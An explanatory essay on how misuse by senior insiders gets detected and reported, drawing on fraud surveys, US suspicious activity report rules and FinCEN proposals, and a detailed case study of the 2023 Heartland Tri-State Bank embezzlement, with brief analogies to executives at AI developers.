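# Reporting suspected misuse by senior insiders: from banks to AI developers

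## Why suspected misuse by senior staff is hard to report

A senior insider is an executive, director or technical lead who has authority over colleagues and wide access to an organisation's systems or assets. Much of this is privileged access, meaning permission to view, change or copy things that ordinary staff cannot, such as a bank's payment systems. Someone who notices a clerk misusing it can tell the clerk's manager, but if the manager is the suspect, both the person who notices and the investigators may work for that manager. The chief executive who embezzled from Heartland Tri-State Bank in 2023 had roughly this kind of authority over staff.

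At a company that develops AI, a senior insider could misuse other kinds of assets by copying model weights out of the company, tampering with a training run, or hiding the result of a safety evaluation. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. A training run is the computation that produces or changes those weights. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves badly, and developers often use the results to decide whether to release it.

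Escalation means passing a suspicion to someone with more authority or independence than the person who first had it. This can happen through an internal channel, such as a compliance office or the board, or through an external channel to a regulator, the police or another outside body. Some external reports are compulsory. American banks, for example, must send the Treasury a confidential report when they suspect certain crimes, including crimes by their own officers. Letting a suspect know about a report, or a plan to make one, is called tipping off, and it can lead the suspect to destroy evidence or go after the reporter. Punishing someone for making a report is called retaliation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) defines it broadly as any act or omission at work that is prompted by a report and may cause the reporter unjustified detriment. Its examples include dismissal,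 a bad reference and a psychiatric referral.

### Four steps

Four things have to happen before anyone stops a senior insider. Someone has to see the act, recognise it as wrong and report it, and the recipient then has to do something about the report. A failure at any step ends the matter, so the overall chance of stopping the insider is the product of the chances of success at each step.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the chance that someone sees the act is 0.8, the chance that a person who sees it recognises it as wrong is 0.6, the chance that a person who recognises it reports it is 0.5, and the chance that the recipient acts on the report is 0.5. Then the chance that the misuse leads to any action is

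0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12,

or about one in eight, although none of the four numbers looks hopeless by itself. Better surveillance does little here: if someone were certain to see the act, the result would rise only to 0.15. If everyone who recognised a wrong reported it, the result would double to 0.24, and a recipient who always acted would have the same effect.

Extra witnesses help less than one might hope. Each witness has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 chance of recognising and reporting what they saw. If three people see the act and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The act must also be visible (a 0.8 chance) and the recipient must act on the report (a 0.5 chance), which lowers the overall chance of action to about 0.26. However many witnesses there are, that chance cannot exceed 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 while every report goes to the same recipient.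 Assuming independence is also optimistic, because three people who fear the same boss will tend to keep quiet together.

Seniority lowers all four numbers. It lowers the first because a senior person's misuse can look exactly like authorised work. An alert that fires when someone exceeds their permissions does not fire when an executive copies a file they are allowed to copy, so the only visible trace may be an ordinary line in a log.

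At the second step, subordinates defer. An engineer who watches the head of research send model weights to an unfamiliar server will probably assume that there is a partnership or an audit that nobody mentioned, and most of the time the engineer will be right. Doubt of this sort does seem to keep people quiet. Horbach, Breit and colleagues (2020), in *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct*, surveyed staff at eight European universities and asked those who knew of a case of misconduct what they had done about it. Respondents told them of 13 cases of fabricated data, of which 11 led to a report, and 60 of plagiarism, of which 38 did. For disputes over authorship the figure was 16 of 49, and for cherry-picked results 9 of 28. (Falsified data, at 6 of 14, fits the pattern less well.)

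The third step is harder because reports normally go up the line of management, and so may pass through the suspect or the suspect's friends. One doctoral student in the survey told a supervisor but went no further because that would have damaged their relationship. Another told a professor, who insisted on keeping the case from the ethics officer and fixing it privately. Professors said they had reported 67% of the cases they knew of, compared with 39% for doctoral students and teaching assistants. Staff with permanent contracts said they had reported 59%, compared with 31% for those with temporary ones. These numbers are rough because only 194 people, out of nearly 21,000 academic staff, answered the relevant questions, and Horbach and colleagues could not separate the effect of rank from that of age.

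They also conflict with a larger study. Oelrich's *Intention without action?* (2021) surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia and found no sign that a person's own status or power made them more likely to report. The suspect's rank may matter more. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review of research on willingness to report, covers five studies of the wrongdoer's status, and in all five people were less willing to report someone above them. The review concerns intentions, which are easier to collect data on than actions. But Oelrich compared the two and found that people facing a hypothetical choice underestimate how much fear of retaliation would affect a real one. If that fear is what protects superiors, surveys of intentions probably understate the problem.

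Once someone reports a senior insider, the suspect can steer the inquiry. An executive may choose the investigator, set the scope, control the logs, or decide the investigator's next promotion. The European Union's whistleblowing directive requires organisations to have an impartial person or department follow up internal reports, but this is hard to arrange when the suspect is the chief executive. The directive also lets people report directly to an outside authority. It protects those who go public if they have reasonable grounds to fear that someone will destroy evidence or that the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

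### What fraud investigators find

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys fraud investigators every two years. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which someone defrauded the organisation they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, followed by internal audit (15%) and management review (13%). Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and most of the rest came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources.

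Colleagues speaking up matters more than any other single means of detection. But whistleblowers who reported to a person rather than through a hotline or web form most often went first to their direct supervisor (32%). This is usually sensible, but it is a bad choice if the supervisor is the thief.

The figures by rank of offender are stark:

| Offender | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection | Dismissed | No punishment |
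|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

The median loss from fraud by an owner or executive is 9.5 times that from fraud by an ordinary employee, but silence explains at most part of this gap. Executives' frauds lasted about 2.9 times as long. They also cost about 3.3 times as much per month, presumably because executives can reach larger sums. The difficulty of reporting executives would mainly affect how long their frauds last, and the longer duration has other possible causes, such as better concealment.

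The investigators also named the main weakness behind each fraud. In 19% of all cases, it was that someone had overridden an existing control. The third most common weakness in executives' frauds was a poor example from the top, while in frauds by lower ranks it was a lack of management review.

ACFE's sample contains only known frauds, which biases what it shows about senior insiders. ACFE asked each investigator for the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted it only if the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who did it. Asking for the largest case inflates the losses. The other conditions exclude frauds that nobody noticed or reported, and those where a senior person stopped the investigation. The 43% is therefore the share of discovered frauds exposed by tips, and the share of all frauds exposed this way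 is unknown. The true share committed by owners and executives could also be well above 16% if they are better at stopping inquiries, but the data can't show whether they are. ACFE also counts only misuse for personal enrichment, so its figures apply at best by analogy to a researcher who tampers with a safety evaluation.

### A second approver who always says yes

A common defence against a single bad actor is dual control, a rule that a sensitive action needs two people. It helps only if the second person would sometimes refuse. Let *p* be the chance that the first person proposes a harmful action and *r* the chance that the second person refuses to approve it. The harmful action goes ahead with probability *p*(1 − *r*). If *p* is 0.02 and *r* is 0.9 (invented numbers), dual control cuts the risk from 0.02 to 0.002. If the second person always obeys the first, *r* is zero and the risk stays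 at 0.02. In practice the result may be a little worse, since an action with two signatures looks more legitimate to anyone who finds it later.

Airline accident records show people deferring in this way. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1994), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, studied 37 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the flight crew's conduct was a cause or contributing factor. It identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake. In more than 80% of the accidents, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring, an arrangement used on only about half of ordinary flights. Crews made 51 errors of tactical judgement, such as continuing an unstable landing approach, and 28 went unchallenged.

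The NTSB suggested two reasons. A first officer may worry that the captain will take a question as a challenge to the captain's authority. And 20 of the 28 unchallenged errors were failures to act, which offer no obvious moment to object. The second reason applies to AI developers too, since an executive who quietly leaves out a safety evaluation gives the second approver nothing to refuse. However, the sample has the same flaw as ACFE's. It excludes flights that avoided an accident because the first officer spoke up and the captain listened, so the study cannot show how often first officers defer. The captains also weren't hiding anything, as a senior insider might hide misuse.

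Dual control has had mixed results in experiments, even where differences in rank could not explain them. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, added a second decision-maker on the briber's side of a laboratory bribery game. This reduced bribes when people played repeatedly but made no difference when they played once. For dual control to work on a senior insider, the second approver probably needs at least to be someone whose pay and promotion the insider does not control, and who knows enough about the action to judge it.

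### Misuse, disagreement and honest error

Misuse means using access or authority for a purpose that the organisation has not authorised, or deceiving the people entitled to decide. An executive can alarm staff without doing either. If an executive openly releases a model earlier than the safety team wanted, within the powers the board has granted, the team may think the decision reckless, but this is a policy disagreement, and the team should contest it wherever the company makes policy. An executive who misreads an evaluation and approves a release as a result has made an honest error. Somebody should report that quickly too, but as a fault to fix, without accusing the executive.

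A policy dispute, an honest error and misuse can all look the same to a subordinate. They differ in what the executive had authority to do, what they knew and what they hid, and a junior colleague usually cannot see any of this. A policy dispute also becomes possible misuse if the executive misleads the board about the evaluation, and so does an honest error if the executive finds it and covers it up.

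Reporters should not have to establish whether misuse occurred before they report it. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects them if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. They keep that protection even if they turn out to be wrong, but face penalties for knowingly reporting a falsehood.

Many reports will be mistaken, which is the main reason an accused executive needs fair treatment. Suppose that 5 of 100 unusual transfers of model weights by senior staff are misuse. If colleagues recognise 60% of the misuse and wrongly suspect 10% of the legitimate transfers, they will have 3 sound suspicions and 9 or 10 mistaken ones. These numbers are invented, but whenever misuse is rare, most suspicions will fall on innocent people. Executives also make enemies through their ordinary work, and a rival can use a reporting channel to harm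 them.

The directive therefore gives the accused the presumption of innocence, the right to be heard and the right to see their file, and it requires authorities to protect the accused's identity during the investigation. The right to be heard can conflict with the need to avoid tipping off the suspect. An investigator can ease most of this conflict by copying the logs and cutting off the suspect's ability to alter them before putting the allegation to the suspect. These protections also help reporters. If opening an inquiry would ruin even an innocent executive, a cautious board will want something close to proof before it opens one, and a subordinate with a suspicion and one line from a log will almost never have that.

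## The American duty on banks to report suspicious activity, including by their own officers

A company that suspects its chief executive of theft can usually decide whether to tell anyone outside, but an American bank has much less choice. It must send a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that collects these reports and lets law enforcement agencies search them. Each federal bank regulator has its own version of the duty. The version for national banks, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises, dates from 1996 and is section 21.11 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The government publishes the current text online in the eCFR as *Suspicious Activity Report*.

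### When a bank must file

| What the bank detects | Minimum amount | Does the bank need a suspect? |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected federal crime by one of its own directors, officers, employees or agents | None | Yes |
| A suspected federal crime by anyone else | $5,000 | Yes |
| A suspected federal crime by a person unknown | $25,000 | No |
| A transaction that may involve money laundering or break the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against laundering | $5,000 | No |

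For the crimes in the first three rows, the bank must also believe that it was a victim or that someone used it to commit the crime. The bank adds related amounts together, so six thefts of $900 by the same customer total $5,400 and exceed the $5,000 threshold.

The banking regulators' rules set no minimum amount for reporting insiders. FinCEN's parallel rule for all banks, the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, has a $5,000 threshold and no separate category for insiders. The regulators are probably stricter because a small theft by an officer may be the visible part of a larger one, and because it bears on whether the officer should be running a bank.

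A bank has to report an insider only if it has a "substantial basis" for identifying that person, a phrase the rule does not define. The bank need only suspect the crime itself, but the wording about identity is, if anything, more demanding for insiders than for outsiders. The bank needs a substantial basis for identifying an insider as having committed the crime or helped with it, whereas for an outsider it needs a substantial basis only for identifying "a possible suspect or group of suspects".

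Suppose $900 disappears from a vault to which four managers have keys. The bank may have no substantial basis for naming any one of them, and the sum is far below the other thresholds, so the bank probably has no duty to report, though it may still file voluntarily. The zero threshold therefore helps only once someone has evidence against a particular person, and a senior insider who controls the records can limit that evidence.

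A bank must file within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may be a basis for a report, even if its internal inquiry is unfinished. If it has no suspect on the day of detection, it may take another 30 days to identify one, up to a limit of 60 days in total. If the violation is continuing, the bank must also telephone law enforcement and the OCC immediately. This call is very important when the suspect is a senior insider, because an executive with authority over payments could empty a small bank well within 30 days.

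### When the suspect sits on the board

Management must normally report every SAR it files promptly to the board, or to a committee of directors or executive officers that the board has chosen. Because the suspect could be on that committee, the rule has an exception. If the suspect is a director or executive officer, the bank must not notify that person, and it must notify all the directors who are not suspects instead of only a committee. California has since adopted a similar exclusion for accused officers in its law on large AI developers.

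Banks under other regulators have had less explicit instructions. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation H*, as amended in 2003, requires management to notify the board or a board committee of a report, with no exception for a suspected director. The Federal Reserve supervised Heartland, which filed its report late. The suspect still has no right to hear of the report, because the Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported the transaction. BankersOnline's *Reporting SARs to the Board of Directors* quotes guidance from 2001 that a bank whose usual policy would notify a suspected president or director should depart from the policy, document that it did so, and tell suitable senior staff who are not involved.

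BankersOnline warns that a court can order a bank to hand over its board minutes. Many banks therefore refer to a SAR in the minutes by its file number and leave out the suspect's name.

The exception has a large gap because it applies only if the bank files. Section 21.11 does not bar a suspected president from joining the discussion of whether there is a substantial basis, or from choosing who investigates. A bank could comply fully with the rule on notice and still let the suspect decide that there was nothing to report.

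### Secrecy, liability and penalties

A bank and its directors, officers, employees and agents may not disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal its existence. If a private litigant subpoenas a SAR, the bank must refuse to produce it and notify both the OCC and FinCEN. The bank may give the report to FinCEN, the OCC and law enforcement agencies, and it may share the underlying facts more widely. For example, it may include those facts in certain employment references, so a bank that dismisses an officer for theft can use such a reference to warn the next employer, as long as it does not mention the report.

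In September 2026, the five federal agencies concerned restated the distinction between the facts of a transaction and a report about it, mainly because banks had said they did not know what they could tell customers about suspected fraud. According to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), a bank may discuss a transaction's dates, amounts and parties with the subject of a SAR, and may ask what the transaction was for. The conversation is lawful even if a well-informed person could deduce from it that the bank had probably filed a SAR. The statement does not change any legal requirements.

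Although it concerns customers, the regulation behind it applies the same rule to everyone, including suspects who work at the bank. Once the records are secure, an investigator can ask an executive to explain a strange transfer without committing the offence of revealing the SAR. Banks may still be more cautious than the law requires. National Law Review warns that a bank can face penalties and lawsuits if an employee even implies that it has filed a SAR, and that the employee may be dismissed.

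The law protects a bank and its staff from liability to anyone they report, both for making the report and for not telling that person about it. The protection covers voluntary reports as well as compulsory ones. An executive reported on a mistaken suspicion will therefore find it very hard to win damages for defamation.

But protection from a lawsuit doesn't stop the executive from firing the employee who made the report. An older federal law forbids insured banks to retaliate against employees who report a possible violation to a federal banking agency or the Attorney General. Its text does not mention employees who tell only a colleague or the compliance office, as most people would do first.

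If a bank fails to file, its supervisor can take action against the bank and against its directors, officers and employees personally. If the failure also breaks FinCEN's own rule, FinCEN can impose a fine.

### A bank president takes $900

Suppose the president of a national bank moves $900 from a customer's dormant account to a personal one. An operations clerk finds the transfer on 3 March and tells the compliance officer.

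Embezzlement of any amount by a bank officer is a federal crime, though it is only a misdemeanour up to $1,000. The bank is a victim because it still owes the customer the money. The record includes the president's login and a destination account in the president's name, which surely give the bank a substantial basis for identifying the president. The bank must therefore file by 2 April. If a customer had taken the same $900, the bank would have had no duty to report it under this part of the rule.

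If the compliance officer then finds that the president has made a similar transfer every Friday since January, the violation is probably continuing, and the bank has to telephone law enforcement and the OCC at once. It still has to file the written report by 2 April.

The bank has seven directors, including the president, and must notify the other six. One of them is the president's oldest friend. Friendship does not make someone a suspect, so the bank must tell the friend too, and the friend would break the law by passing the news on. If there is evidence that the friend helped with the transfers, the friend becomes a suspect and the bank notifies only the other five directors.

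The compliance officer may ask the president what the transfers were for. If the president produces a letter showing that the customer had asked for them, the suspicion was an honest mistake, and the president has no good claim against anyone who reported it.

All this assumes that the compliance officer acts. The duty to file belongs to the bank, and section 21.11 contains no instructions for a clerk whose compliance officer replies that the president must have had a reason. The clerk can report directly to the OCC or FinCEN with the same protection from liability, but has to think of that option without guidance.

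### Millions of reports

Banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) with FinCEN in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day, which is too many for anyone to read closely. Banks have complained for years that most of the effort is wasted. The best-known evidence is *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. Those institutions reviewed about 16 million automated alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 SARs. Among those that kept track, the median institution heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its SARs.

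Law enforcement agencies reply that a telephone call to the bank is a bad measure of use, because investigators search the database by name or account number, often long after the bank filed, and the bank never learns of it. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for its report *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), and 72% said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This seems a fair reply to the 4% figure, but it doesn't show how many suspicious activity reports are useful. The survey also covered other reports, such as those on large cash transactions, and an investigator who found one useful report in four years would count as a user. An agency could rely heavily on the database even if most of the reports in it were never read.

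Neither figure separates reports about bank insiders from other reports. Reports about insiders may well be more useful than average, since the bank knows who the suspect is and holds most of the records.

Some of the volume comes from defensive filing, in which a bank reports activity it does not find very suspicious in order to avoid criticism later. Suppose a report costs $200 to prepare, a missed report costs the bank $1 million if examiners discover it, and they discover one missed report in ten. If *p* is the chance that the activity was reportable, the expected cost of not reporting it is *p* × 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,000 × *p*. This exceeds $200 whenever *p* is above 0.2%. A bank that cared only about its own costs would therefore report customers who were almost certainly innocent, and because it is protected from liability, those customers could not make it pay for the mistake.

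### When the officer who files works for the suspect

The same calculation can favor silence when the suspect is the bank's president. The compliance officer bears little of the bank's $1 million penalty. Suppose the officer would personally face a $50,000 penalty for a missed report, again with a one-in-ten chance of discovery. Silence would then cost the officer at most $5,000 on average. If reporting the president brings a 30% chance of losing a job worth $100,000 to the officer, filing would cost $30,000 on average. The officer would therefore expect to lose less by keeping quiet, even when certain of the president's guilt.

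These numbers don't account for conscience, and many people report anyway. But they suggest that a high volume of SARs about customers is not evidence that banks reliably report their own executives, since banks can file far too many reports about customers and still file too few about executives.

It is hard to check whether this happens, because a suppressed report leaves little trace outside the bank. National Law Review's *FinCEN's April 1, 2026 NPRM (Notice of Proposed Rulemaking)* argues that SARs describe transactions and so miss what managers did internally, such as overriding a monitoring system or suppressing a colleague's concern. The article claims that most employees who saw such failures stayed silent, but gives no figures. Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which staff repeatedly recommend reporting a customer and management refuses because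 the customer brings in so much revenue. The written recommendations would then be important evidence. Legal 500 adds that an employee's disagreement with a decision not to file is not enough by itself, since many such decisions are reasonable.

Regulators recently made this kind of evidence a little scarcer by telling banks that they need not document a decision not to file, although FinCEN had previously encouraged it. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes Treasury Undersecretary Hurley acknowledging the industry's complaint that the paperwork had become "increasingly onerous". The change is sensible for the thousands of routine alerts about customers. But when the suspicion is about an executive, a dated note of who decided not to report and why may be the only record an examiner could later find, so a bank would do well to keep writing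 one.

Britain gives individual employees a clearer route. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, people who work in banks and other regulated businesses must report as soon as practicable if they know or suspect, or have reasonable grounds to know or suspect, that someone is laundering money. Failing to do so is a crime. They can report to the firm's nominated officer or directly to the National Crime Agency. A nominated officer who fails to pass on a well-founded suspicion also commits a crime. British law treats a thief who keeps stolen money as laundering it and sets no minimum amount, so the $900 theft would count.

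The British duty falls on the individual clerk, and an employee whose nominated officer works for the suspect has a lawful alternative. The tipping-off offence is narrower than the American ban. It applies where a disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation, and carries up to two years in prison. A drawback of personal criminal liability is that it gives each employee a reason to file defensively as well.

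The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, (EU) 2024/1624, applies from July 2027. It requires banks to report suspicions to a national financial intelligence unit whatever the amount, and forbids them to tell the customer or other outsiders. Because compliance officers are in a weak position, a bank that removes one must also tell its supervisor and state whether the removal was related to the officer's work under the regulation. The officer can give the supervisor their own account. A dominant chief executive could still mistreat the officer, but could not replace the officer without the supervisor being told.

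### The proposals of 2026

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed two sets of relevant changes, one of which concerns the compliance programmes that banks must run. FinCEN (2026) wants banks to put more effort into high-risk activity and less into what it calls a "check-the-box" exercise. Once a bank had properly established a programme, its regulator could take certain kinds of action only over the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first.

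This partly addresses the banks' complaint about volume, but it does not change the SAR rule itself. Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) lists changes to SARs and more openness from law enforcement about how it uses SARs among the reforms that the proposal does not cover.

Banks must already have someone independent test their programmes. Under the proposal, the compliance officer and anyone who reports to that officer, even indirectly, would generally not count as independent, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. That would make it harder for one executive to control both a bank's compliance work and the testing of it. However, the bank regulators' companion proposal would let "appropriate senior management" approve the programme in place of the board (Compliance Alliance, 2026). At a bank with a domineering chief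 executive, the person most able to misuse the bank could then approve the system meant to catch such misuse.

The other proposal would set up the procedures for paying whistleblowers. Congress authorised the awards in a law of January 2021 and strengthened them in December 2022. Under FinCEN's *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), people whose information led to a successful case would share between 10% and 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceeded $1 million. For smaller cases FinCEN would presume the full 30%, so whistleblowers would normally receive $600,000 from a case that brought in $2 million. The tip could concern a violation of the Bank Secrecy Act or of certain sanctions laws. Whistleblowers could stay anonymous, but they would need a lawyer to claim an award that way. Nobody could lawfully hinder them from contacting the Treasury or the Justice Department.

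An award of this size could change the compliance officer's calculation, but only in large cases. The clerk would get no award for the $900 theft, because embezzlement is not in itself a violation of the Bank Secrecy Act, and failing to report such a small sum would break the OCC's rule but probably not FinCEN's, which has a $5,000 threshold. The new law's ban on retaliation also excludes insured banks and credit unions, so their staff have to rely on the older laws.

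Another problem is that officers, directors, and staff whose main work is audit or compliance would have to wait at least 120 days after obtaining information before giving it to FinCEN, or lose their claim to an award. The same would apply to anyone who learned of the violation through the company's internal reporting process. FinCEN reasons that a company with a good compliance system should have time to investigate and come forward itself, and that an immediate reward might tempt staff to bypass the system.

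The waiting period makes sense where the company is willing to act. Where the president is blocking the report, a compliance officer who wanted the award would have to wait to report to FinCEN until 90 days after the bank's 30-day deadline had passed. The officer could report sooner but would forgo the award. FinCEN mentions no exception for cases where the suspect runs the company when it explains the waiting period, and one would be worth adding.

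Neither proposal seems to be in force. Comments on the compliance proposal closed on 9 June 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. The new rules would take effect only 12 months after FinCEN issued them. FinCEN already accepts whistleblowers' tips, but as of 30 November, according to Legal 500, it would not process or pay awards until it finalized the rule.

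## Heartland Tri-State Bank: embezzlement by the chief executive, 2023

The chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank took $47.1 million from the bank in less than six weeks, even though it had most of the controls that examiners look for in a small American bank. The fullest account is the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024), which the law required because the failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund more than $50 million.

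The bank had four branches and about $139 million in assets, and lent mainly to farmers around Elkhart, a Kansas town of about 2,000 people. Its chief executive, Shan Hanes, had worked there or at its predecessor for about 30 years. In 2011 he led the investors who bought the bank, and he was one of the larger shareholders in its holding company. He had also chaired the Kansas Bankers Association.

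### Ten wires

In late 2022 Hanes began discussing cryptocurrency with a stranger on WhatsApp. It was a scam that investigators call pig butchering, in which criminals show the victim large, fictitious profits and then demand ever larger payments to release them. Hanes spent his own savings, stole from his church and an investment club, and then stole from the bank. BankBeat, a banking news site, lists the wire transfers he admitted to in his plea agreement. The table compares their daily totals with the bank's limit for each sender.

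| Date in 2023 | Sent that day | Daily limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May | $1.5m | $5m | $1.5m |
| 31 May | $1.5m | $5m | $3.0m |
| 2 June (two wires) | $6.7m | $5m | $9.7m |
| 14 June | $10.0m | $5m | $19.7m |
| 20 June | $1.4m | $5m | $21.1m |
| 23 June | $10.3m | $5m | $31.4m |
| 27 June | $3.3m | $3m | $34.7m |
| 5 July | $8.0m | $3m | $42.7m |
| 7 July | $4.4m | $3m | $47.1m |

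These are the ten wires the inspector general counted. The Department of Justice also counted ten when Hanes pleaded guilty, but it counted eleven in its later statement, in the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison* (2024). The extra one is probably a $5,000 wire he sent on 17 May.

Heartland had $13.7 million in capital at the end of March, so by 14 June Hanes had already sent away more than the bank could afford to lose. Regulators could not see this because banks send them accounts only once a quarter. Heartland had filed in April and did not have to file again until 30 July.

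The bank borrowed most of the money. It drew about $24 million from its credit lines at a correspondent bank (a larger bank that processed its wires) and about $21 million from a federal home loan bank, from which it had borrowed nothing in the previous three years. The inspector general could not determine who had arranged the loans or what reason they gave.

### What happened to each control

The simplest control was the daily limit built into the bank's wire software. Staff exceeded it on three of the six days they sent wires before 24 June. That day, a day after the largest wire, the board cut the limit from $5 million to $3 million, and staff exceeded the new limit on all three of the remaining days they sent wires. The inspector general does not explain why the board acted when it did, or how employees got a $10 million wire past a limit in the software.

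According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, employees who followed the bank's policies would not have processed the wires that led to its failure. That is true of the wires Hanes requested, but a daily limit only controls how fast money leaves. He could have requested smaller wires on more days, and at $3 million a day he would have used up the bank's capital in five days without breaking any limit.

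The policy of 24 June also required more than one employee to complete each wire and an officer to approve it. Examiners had credited the bank with dual controls in earlier years too. Staff followed the dual control rule even while breaking the limits. The policy also required the information technology officer to monitor compliance and report to the board periodically, but the last three wires went out within two weeks of its adoption.

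Heartland's policy required a suspicious activity report (SAR) for insider abuse of any amount, and required the compliance officer to check whether wires fitted the customer's business. These wires plainly didn't fit, because the requests named a cryptocurrency platform and only one of the 16 wires the bank had sent in April 2022 exceeded $1 million. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had considered reporting Hanes before the bank filed a SAR on 24 July.

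The inspector general could not establish when staff first had grounds for suspicion, and so when the 30-day reporting period began. A report on 24 July would have been on time only if nobody had such grounds before 24 June, by which time seven of the ten wires had already been sent. Meeting the deadline would not have saved the bank. If staff had become suspicious on 2 June, when they first broke the limit, they could still have filed on time on 2 July, after $34.7 million had gone. To save the bank, someone would have had to make the immediate telephone call that the rules require when a crime is continuing.

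Examiners had also praised the bank for reconciling its accounts promptly and independently. When they arrived in July 2023, the bank had $36.2 million in a suspense account, which temporarily holds unexplained items. One interviewee told the inspector general that this had obscured the bank's losses.

### Why two signatures were not enough

The finance chief and other employees approved the wires. Business journalist John Engen reports in *Victim or Perpetrator?* (2025) that the finance chief, who signed off on eight of them, was also the bank's compliance officer and one of its directors. One of Hanes's subordinates was therefore the second approver, the officer responsible for reporting crimes, and a member of the board that was supposed to oversee him.

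Hanes requested ten large wires, and staff sent them all. If staff had had even a 25% chance of refusing each one, independently of the others, the chance of all ten going through would have been 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Their decisions were probably not independent, because someone who refuses the fourth wire has to explain why they approved the first three. The first request was therefore the best one to refuse, but at $1.5 million it was also one of the least alarming.

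The inspector general thinks employees were reluctant to question Hanes because he dominated the bank, was prominent in the town and was the approvers' boss. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The reviewers interviewed officials at the Federal Reserve, the state regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), but nobody who had worked at Heartland. One interviewee said that when a dominant chief executive abuses a bank, most of the employees involved say they were following orders.

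Deception is another explanation. NBC 6's *Cryptocurrency ‘pig butchering’ scam wrecks Kansas bank, sends ex-CEO to prison* reports that prosecutors said Hanes made many misrepresentations to get at the money, and BankBeat reports that he lied to both staff and directors about what the wires were for. He may have been more convincing because he believed in the investment himself. Hanes told the court in *Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) that he had lost more than $1.1 million of his own in the scheme, most of it in the bank's stock.

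The two explanations call for different safeguards. An approver who is afraid of the boss needs protection from retaliation, while one who has been deceived needs a way to check the boss's story. At Heartland, fear probably made the deception easier, because people who are reluctant to question someone will accept a weak excuse from them.

The inspector general also blames a lack of awareness of cryptocurrency scams, which seems the weakest of the three explanations. Employees could see that $10 million exceeded the $5 million limit without knowing anything about cryptocurrency. Hanes had also told an interviewer in 2022 that awareness of cryptocurrency was a priority for his board.

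### How the news reached the regulators

At 7:40 a.m. on 5 July, Hanes called Brian Mitchell, a neighbour who farmed, owned cinemas and banked at Heartland. When they met at the bank, Hanes asked to borrow $12 million for ten days and offered $1 million in return. Mitchell told him he was being scammed and refused. Mitchell also asked whether Hanes was using the bank's money, and Hanes said no. Staff wired another $8 million later that day and $4.4 million two days after that.

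The following week, an employee who looked very stressed stopped Mitchell in the bank and said that Hanes had wired money out, Mitchell told CNBC in a report carried by NBC 6. Mitchell spoke to a director that night, who went to see a lawyer the same evening.

An employee who knew about the wires told Mitchell, a customer, who told the board. The employee could have gone straight to a director or a regulator, but Mitchell may have seemed safer because he did not work for Hanes. Luckily, Hanes had already asked Mitchell for money, so Mitchell understood at once what the employee was telling him.

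The board had missed earlier hints. Jim Tucker, a director, told Engen that he first heard of an unusually large wire in early July, along with a plausible story about Hanes helping a young borrower. When the board heard of another large wire, Hanes called it a mistake. After Mitchell's warning, Hanes admitted that he had put the bank's money into cryptocurrency and asked the directors to borrow $18 million more. He said this would earn a $20 million profit and was the only way to save the bank. The directors unanimously refused.

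Hanes made his final request for the money in person at a board meeting, so the suspect was in the room while the directors decided what to do. He may also have misled them about the bank's insurance. Mitchell told the Kansas journalist McCoy, in *A bank failure shattered trust in this Kansas town*, that days before the collapse Hanes supposedly said the bank had $100 million of liability cover, when the real figure appeared to be about $2 million.

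The finance chief told the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City about the wires on Friday 21 July, 52 days after the first of the ten and two weeks after the last. The finance chief filed the SAR on Monday 24 July, and a Federal Reserve employee helped to file a fuller version three days later. The finance chief had also approved most of the wires, and so had reason to worry about what an investigation would find. A bank that wants early reports would do better to have someone who did not approve the transactions make them.

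Examiners reached the bank on 25 July, and management told staff the visit was a surprise audit. Kansas closed the bank on 28 July and another Kansas bank took over its deposits, so depositors lost nothing. NBC 6 reported that the bank fired Hanes within days of Mitchell's warning, but the Federal Reserve Board's *Order of Prohibition Issued Upon Consent*, which banned him from banking in November 2024, lists him as chief executive until the day the bank closed.

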